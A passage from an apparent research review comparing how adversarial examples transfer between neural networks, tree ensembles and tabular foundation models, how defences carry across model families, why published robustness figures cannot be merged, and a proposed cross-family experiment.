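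The surrogate's complexity is a more promising explanation for trees. According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, a complicated surrogate has an irregular loss, so an attack can stop at a point that fools only that model. An example made on a simpler surrogate can fool both simple and complicated targets. A tree ensemble's output changes in many small steps, so it should be a poor surrogate for a smooth neural network, as the matrix suggests. Logistic regression, the simplest model in these studies, should be a good surrogate. In Papernot and colleagues' experiments on digits, 87% of the examples made on logistic regression fooled a decision tree and 91% fooled a support vector machine.

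Attacks can also overfit to the surrogate, even when it is a tree ensemble, because a search can exploit that ensemble's exact thresholds. Li's results give this some support. An attack that changes one feature at a time, choosing whichever hurts XGBoost most, fooled the language models on RT-IoT2022 only 0.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for an attack that changes many features together. The one-at-a-time attack transferred better only to LightGBM on CIC-IDS-2018 (63.1% against 47.8%), where the two tree models agreed on 98% of records. However, it also alters fewer columns, which could make it less disruptive to a language model regardless of overfitting. Many gradient steps don't always prevent transfer, since VIME's examples on LCLD came mostly from ten-step attacks and fooled almost every other model.

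## Does a defence shown to work on one model family tell us about the others?

Published results give little support for expecting a defence that works on one model family, such as neural networks, to protect another, such as boosted trees. The same defence has had very different effects on different models, sometimes within one family, and few studies have attacked defended models from several families under the same conditions.

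### How the families compare without a defence

Djilani and colleagues attacked nine undefended models directly with CAA. The table shows the share of the attacked class that each model still detected.

| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 0.0% | 10.6% | 60.9% |
| STG | 52.6% | 56.9% | 63.6% |
| TabNet | 0.3% | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| TabTransformer | 5.6% | 8.3% | 46.0% |
| VIME | 2.8% | 47.1% | 50.3% |
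| Random forest | 27.5% | 48.3% | 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 10.3% | 16.3% | 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabICL | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |

On all three datasets, the most and least robust models are both neural networks. The gap between them is always at least 48 percentage points, while the averages of the three families never differ by more than 22. A tester therefore learns little about a model's robustness from its family alone.

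The order of the families also changes across datasets. Tree ensembles have the highest average on LCLD and URL and the lowest on WIDS. Djilani and colleagues conclude that the two foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best of the seven other models. Compared with the median of those seven, however, both foundation models do better on LCLD and URL and worse on WIDS.

On WIDS, the forest misses half of the deaths before any attack, although it has the highest Matthews coefficient of the nine models, so its low score partly reflects a cautious threshold. Its score on LCLD is too high, because examples made on VIME reduce it to 6.5%. If each model is scored by its worst result across the nine sets of examples, the forest drops from second to fifth on LCLD, and every model except STG detects at most 10.2% of bad loans.

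Even between two tree ensembles, which one is more robust can depend on the dataset. Under Square Attack, Rajhans and Khawarev found the random forest far more robust than XGBoost on phishing data but less robust on UNSW-NB15. On two other network traffic datasets, NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, the forest's index was only slightly higher (0.482 against 0.460, and 0.492 against 0.438).

### One defence, different results

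In a 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues came close to a fair test of defences across families by applying the same two defences to a neural network and a random forest and attacking both with MOEVA. On LCLD, adversarial retraining stopped most of the attacks on the forest but few of those on the network, so testing it only on the forest would have greatly overstated its value for the network. On CTU, extra constraint columns stopped every attack on the network but did not help the forest, which had little room to improve.

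Rajhans and Khawarev also hardened a network and two tree ensembles, but they changed the method along with the model. They trained the network on added FGSM examples with a budget of 0.05 standard deviations, which raised its Robustness Index by about 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered its clean accuracy by 2% to 4%. For the trees, they used Square Attack examples with a budget of 0.3. This gave XGBoost a much larger robustness gain on phishing data but made the forest slightly less robust. The larger gain for XGBoost could come from the model, the training attack, the budget or the test attack.

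They did not try black-box attacks on the network because they reasoned that attacks with exact gradients are strictly stronger. In Zaro's tests, however, a search that used no gradients reduced a convolutional network's detection rate further than PGD did. Their network's index may therefore be too high, both before and after hardening.

Results do not carry over reliably within a family either. On LCLD, adversarial training greatly improved RLN's score under attack but sharply lowered STG's.

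### Two literatures with little contact

A study has to test both defences and transfer to show whether a defence protects one model family against examples made on another. Of the 53 attack studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 15 tested transfer and 19 tested at least one defence, so at most 15 did both. Only four tested more than one defence.

These counts describe research on attacks, because the review excluded papers mainly about defence. That exclusion left out robust trees, large-spread forests and smoothed stumps, which is why Dyrmishi and colleagues could describe constraint augmentation as the only defence designed specifically for tabular data.

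Most studies of defences evaluate only one model family. All the hardened models in *Tabular Bench* are neural networks. Vos and Verwer, Guo and colleagues, and Andriushchenko and Hein compared their robust trees with other tree methods. Rajhans and Khawarev identify this focus on a single family, usually deep networks, as a gap in the field.

Their own reference list shows how little contact there is, since it contains no method for training robust trees and omits *Tabular Bench*. It does include Square Attack, two of whose designers, Andriushchenko and Hein, had already published their robust boosting method. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* cites the paper in which Kantchelian and colleagues introduced adversarial boosting and their tree attack, but none of the later methods for training robust trees, such as GROOT and TREANT. Work on trees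 has borrowed from work on networks, since Hongge Chen's team took their worst-case objective from Mądry and colleagues. These examples are too few to measure how often the two literatures cite each other.

### Why the published figures cannot be merged

Figures from separate studies are hard to compare across model families, most obviously because the same ε means different things in different studies. Suppose the web addresses in a phishing dataset have between 10 and 1,610 characters, with a standard deviation of 60, and the logarithm of their length has a standard deviation of 0.5. A phisher starts with an address of 60 characters and has a perturbation budget ε of 0.3.

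| Scale | Used by | Characters the phisher can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Hongge Chen and colleagues | 480 |
| −1 to 1 | Guo and colleagues | 240 |
| Standard deviations | Rajhans and Khawarev | 18 |
| Standard deviations of the logarithm | Zaro | about 10 |

The factor that converts one scale into another depends on the feature. For the length of the address, a budget on the 0-to-1 scale is about 27 times as large as the same number of standard deviations, but for a yes/no column with equal numbers of each answer, it is only twice as large. Two is the smallest possible factor, because a feature's standard deviation is never more than half its range.

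Different norms add to the problem, because an L∞ budget and an L2 budget can each allow changes that the other doesn't. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.3 can change all 63 URL features by 0.3 each, for a total L2 distance of 0.3 × √63, or about 2.4. That is almost five times the L2 budget of 0.5 that Djilani and colleagues use. But an attacker with that L2 budget can change a single feature by 0.5, which is more than the L∞ budget allows.

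Studies of different model families also rarely use the same datasets. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted 61 datasets in the 53 studies, and 32 of those datasets appear in only one study. Robust-tree papers often use small standard tables such as breast cancer and diabetes, while studies of adversarially trained networks mostly use LCLD, URL, WIDS and CTU.

Studies of trees often report certified accuracy, while those of networks usually report accuracy under attack. If both cover the same rows and the same changes, then

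certified accuracy of the tree ≤ true robust accuracy of the tree

true robust accuracy of the network ≤ accuracy of the network under attack

A tree is more robust than a network if its certified accuracy is higher than the network's accuracy under attack. If the tree's certified accuracy is lower, the comparison is undecided, because a stronger attack might reduce the network's accuracy. A higher certified accuracy still shows that the tree is more robust if the network's attacker must obey domain constraints and the tree's certificate ignores them, because the certificate also covers the rows that satisfy the constraints.

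Zaro's results meet this condition. On the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, at a budget of 0.5, at least 98.8% of the random forest's detections of attack flows were certified, while the convolutional network detected only 18.7% of attack flows under evasion. Undefended trees are clearly safer on this data, the opposite of the result on WIDS. This advantage may not hold on data where the attacker controls more of the features.

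### Combining unlike models

If models from different families make different mistakes, a vote among them might be harder to fool, depending on which changes fool each model. Suppose three models decide by majority vote, all three reject an applicant's request for $10,000, and the applicant can change the amount by up to $1,000.

- Model A approves requests below $9,900, model B below $9,700 and model C below $9,200. A request for $9,600 fools A and B, so the vote is only as hard to fool as the middle model.
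- Model A approves requests below $9,900, model B approves only above $10,300, and model C rejects every amount within reach. No amount fools two models, so the vote is safe even though A and B are each easy to fool.

*SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) relies on the second kind of disagreement. Its intrusion detector combines a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a neural network. Before the vote, an anomaly detector labels unusual traffic as malicious, and a filter replaces each feature with the median of itself and its two neighbours in the table. The filter comes from image processing, where neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Neighbouring columns of a table may be unrelated, so the filter can erase a genuine extreme value that would have revealed an attack.

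Zaman and Shahzad made FGSM examples on the neural network and ZOO examples on the random forest. On CIC-IDS-2017, the undefended network scored 72.0% and the full system 84.5%. This is a gain of 12.5 percentage points, or 17.4% of the original score, though they report it as 17.4 percentage points.

The gain disappears on a closer look at the scores. For every 200 test rows, 173 in one class and 27 in the other, the published accuracy, precision and F1 scores imply the following counts.

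| Model | Accuracy under attack | Correct in the larger class | Correct in the smaller class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 72.0% | 133 of 173 | 11 of 27 |
| Random forest | 79.5% | 153 of 173 | 6 of 27 |
| Random forest with the filter | 82.0% | 162 of 173 | 2 of 27 |
| Logistic regression | 86.0% | 172 of 173 | 0 of 27 |
| Support vector machine | 86.5% | 173 of 173 | 0 of 27 |
| Vote alone | 83.0% | 165 of 173 | 1 of 27 |
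| Full system | 84.5% | 169 of 173 | 0 of 27 |

The support vector machine predicts the same class for every row and has the highest accuracy. The full system misclassifies every row of the smaller class. The system's higher accuracy comes from predicting the larger class more often, so the experiment is not evidence that combining the models makes them more robust.

Zaman and Shahzad also argue that adversarial examples made on gradient-based models are poorly suited to attacking trees. Djilani and colleagues found otherwise on LCLD, where examples made on VIME overturned 90% of the random forest's correct predictions.

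The same results set a limit on what voting could achieve there. Suppose all nine models vote on each bad loan, and the lender rejects it if at least five flag it. Against examples made on VIME, which don't target the vote, the nine detection rates add up to 131%, so a bad loan receives 1.31 correct votes on average. Since each rejection requires at least five correct votes, the vote would detect at most 26% of bad loans (1.31 / 5), whereas STG alone detects 62.1%.

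On URL and WIDS, the models disagree more about the altered rows, and the same calculation gives no useful limit. A vote might help on those datasets, but the published averages cannot show how often five models fail on the same row.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives a more precise account of when disagreement helps. For any two models tested on the same altered rows,

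error of the other model ≥ error of the attacked model − share of altered rows on which they disagree

If an attack makes one tree wrong on 90 of 100 rows, and another tree disagrees with it on 20 of those rows, the other tree must be wrong on at least 70. The second tree can therefore resist the attack only if it disagrees with the first on the altered rows. The defender does not know those rows in advance, so the study measures disagreement on ordinary rows. This worked fairly well among small decision trees, but it may not work between model families, because in Li's tests agreement on ordinary rows did not predict whether attacks transferred.

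An attacker who knows about a combination can also attack all its members together. The Rashomon set experiments tested this on up to ten trees, using changes meant to fool every tree. The more trees the attack had to fool, the less it damaged each one. This result makes a majority vote look safer than it is, because an attacker needs to fool only six of ten trees to change the vote. The experiments also used only 100 rows from each dataset, and all the models were trees.

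An attacker could run a gradient-free search such as MOEVA on the final output of a vote that includes networks and trees, treating the vote as a single model. Zaman and Shahzad leave attacks designed against their whole system to future work, so their test measures resistance only to adversarial examples made on individual members.

Another way to combine models is to give each one different features rather than a different learning method. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an intrusion detector, built by Debicha and colleagues, that contains three models. One uses the features an attacker can change directly, another uses the features that depend on those, and the third uses the features the attacker cannot change. No attack within the threat model can alter the third model's output. This holds whether or not adversarial examples transfer between models, though the third model's accuracy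 depends on how informative its features are.

### Attackers who harden their surrogates

A transfer test usually generates its adversarial examples on an ordinarily trained surrogate. Research on images suggests that this can make a hardened target look more robust than it is. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) generated examples on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small image classifiers, then tested them on eight larger classifiers. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the altered images, so lower figures mean better transfer.

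| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

With ordinary surrogates, the hardened targets look safer than the undefended ones. With hardened surrogates, they look much less safe.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) used nine attacks and 181 image models. They also found that hardened surrogates work better against hardened targets, but the advantage was much smaller. Even the least effective hardened surrogate reduced accuracy by 4.6 percentage points more than ordinary surrogates did on CIFAR-10, and by 1.7 points more on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

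The two studies disagree about which surrogates work better against undefended targets. Fenaux and colleagues found ordinary surrogates more effective, by 25 points on ImageNet, while Awad and colleagues found the opposite. This may be partly because Awad and colleagues allowed input changes four times as large on ImageNet. They also used only one attack for these tests and trained their own hardened models.

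The tabular evidence does not show which result applies. Djilani and colleagues tested transfer only between undefended models. Simonetto and colleagues (2023) tested hardened networks, and Li tested a hardened tree ensemble, but both used ordinary surrogates. A hardened network also may not be a good surrogate for a hardened tree, because the two defences may make the models rely on different features.

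### The missing experiment

A direct test would cross surrogate, target and defence under a single threat model. It could work as follows:

1. **Choose at least two models from each family, and train each with and without a defence.** For example, the test could use RLN and TabTransformer, a random forest and XGBoost, and current versions of TabPFN and TabICL. Adding altered rows with their correct labels is possible in all three families, since a foundation model can take them as context. This would show whether one method carries over. Robust boosting and other specialised defences would show how robust each family can become.
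2. **Write the allowed changes in dollars, characters or other original units.** Every model faces the same changeable features, limits and domain constraints. Some tree methods accept only one L∞ budget for all features. Dividing each feature by its largest allowed change gives them all a budget of 1. This does not affect which splits a tree can make, and a network can rescale the features again internally.
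3. **Attack every model directly.** The same gradient-free search, with the same number of queries, runs on all of them. Gradient attacks are added for networks and foundation models, and exact or bounded certificates for trees. These direct results are the control against which to judge transfer.
4. **Try every set of examples on every model.** Six models in two versions give 12 surrogates and 12 targets, or 144 combinations. This is affordable because the test needs only 12 sets of examples, each of which serves all the targets.
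5. **Score the models on equal terms.** Before the attacks, the tester sets each model's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on separate, unaltered data. The transfer score counts only successful attacks on rows that both surrogate and target originally classified correctly. Random changes of the same size show how much of the damage needed no surrogate.

For each target and surrogate, the benefit of the defence is

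gain = accuracy of the hardened target − accuracy of the ordinary target

on the same transferred examples. If a hardened model gains against direct attacks but not against examples from other families, the direct attack may be too weak or too similar to the training attack. If the gain disappears only with hardened surrogates, the image result applies to tables as well. A mixed vote can enter the test as another target, provided that the tester also attacks it as a whole.

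Testing whether success on one family predicts success on another would also require many datasets, because each provides only one comparison between, say, the gain for networks and the gain for trees. The two sets of gains would fall in the same order by chance one time in six with three datasets, and one time in 120 with five. *Tabular Bench* has five datasets with written constraints, but Djilani and colleagues had to leave out CTU and the malware data because TabPFNv2 and TabICL could not handle that many features. Newer foundation models may handle more, but someone would still have to work out, for each additional dataset, which features an attacker can change and which rules connect them.
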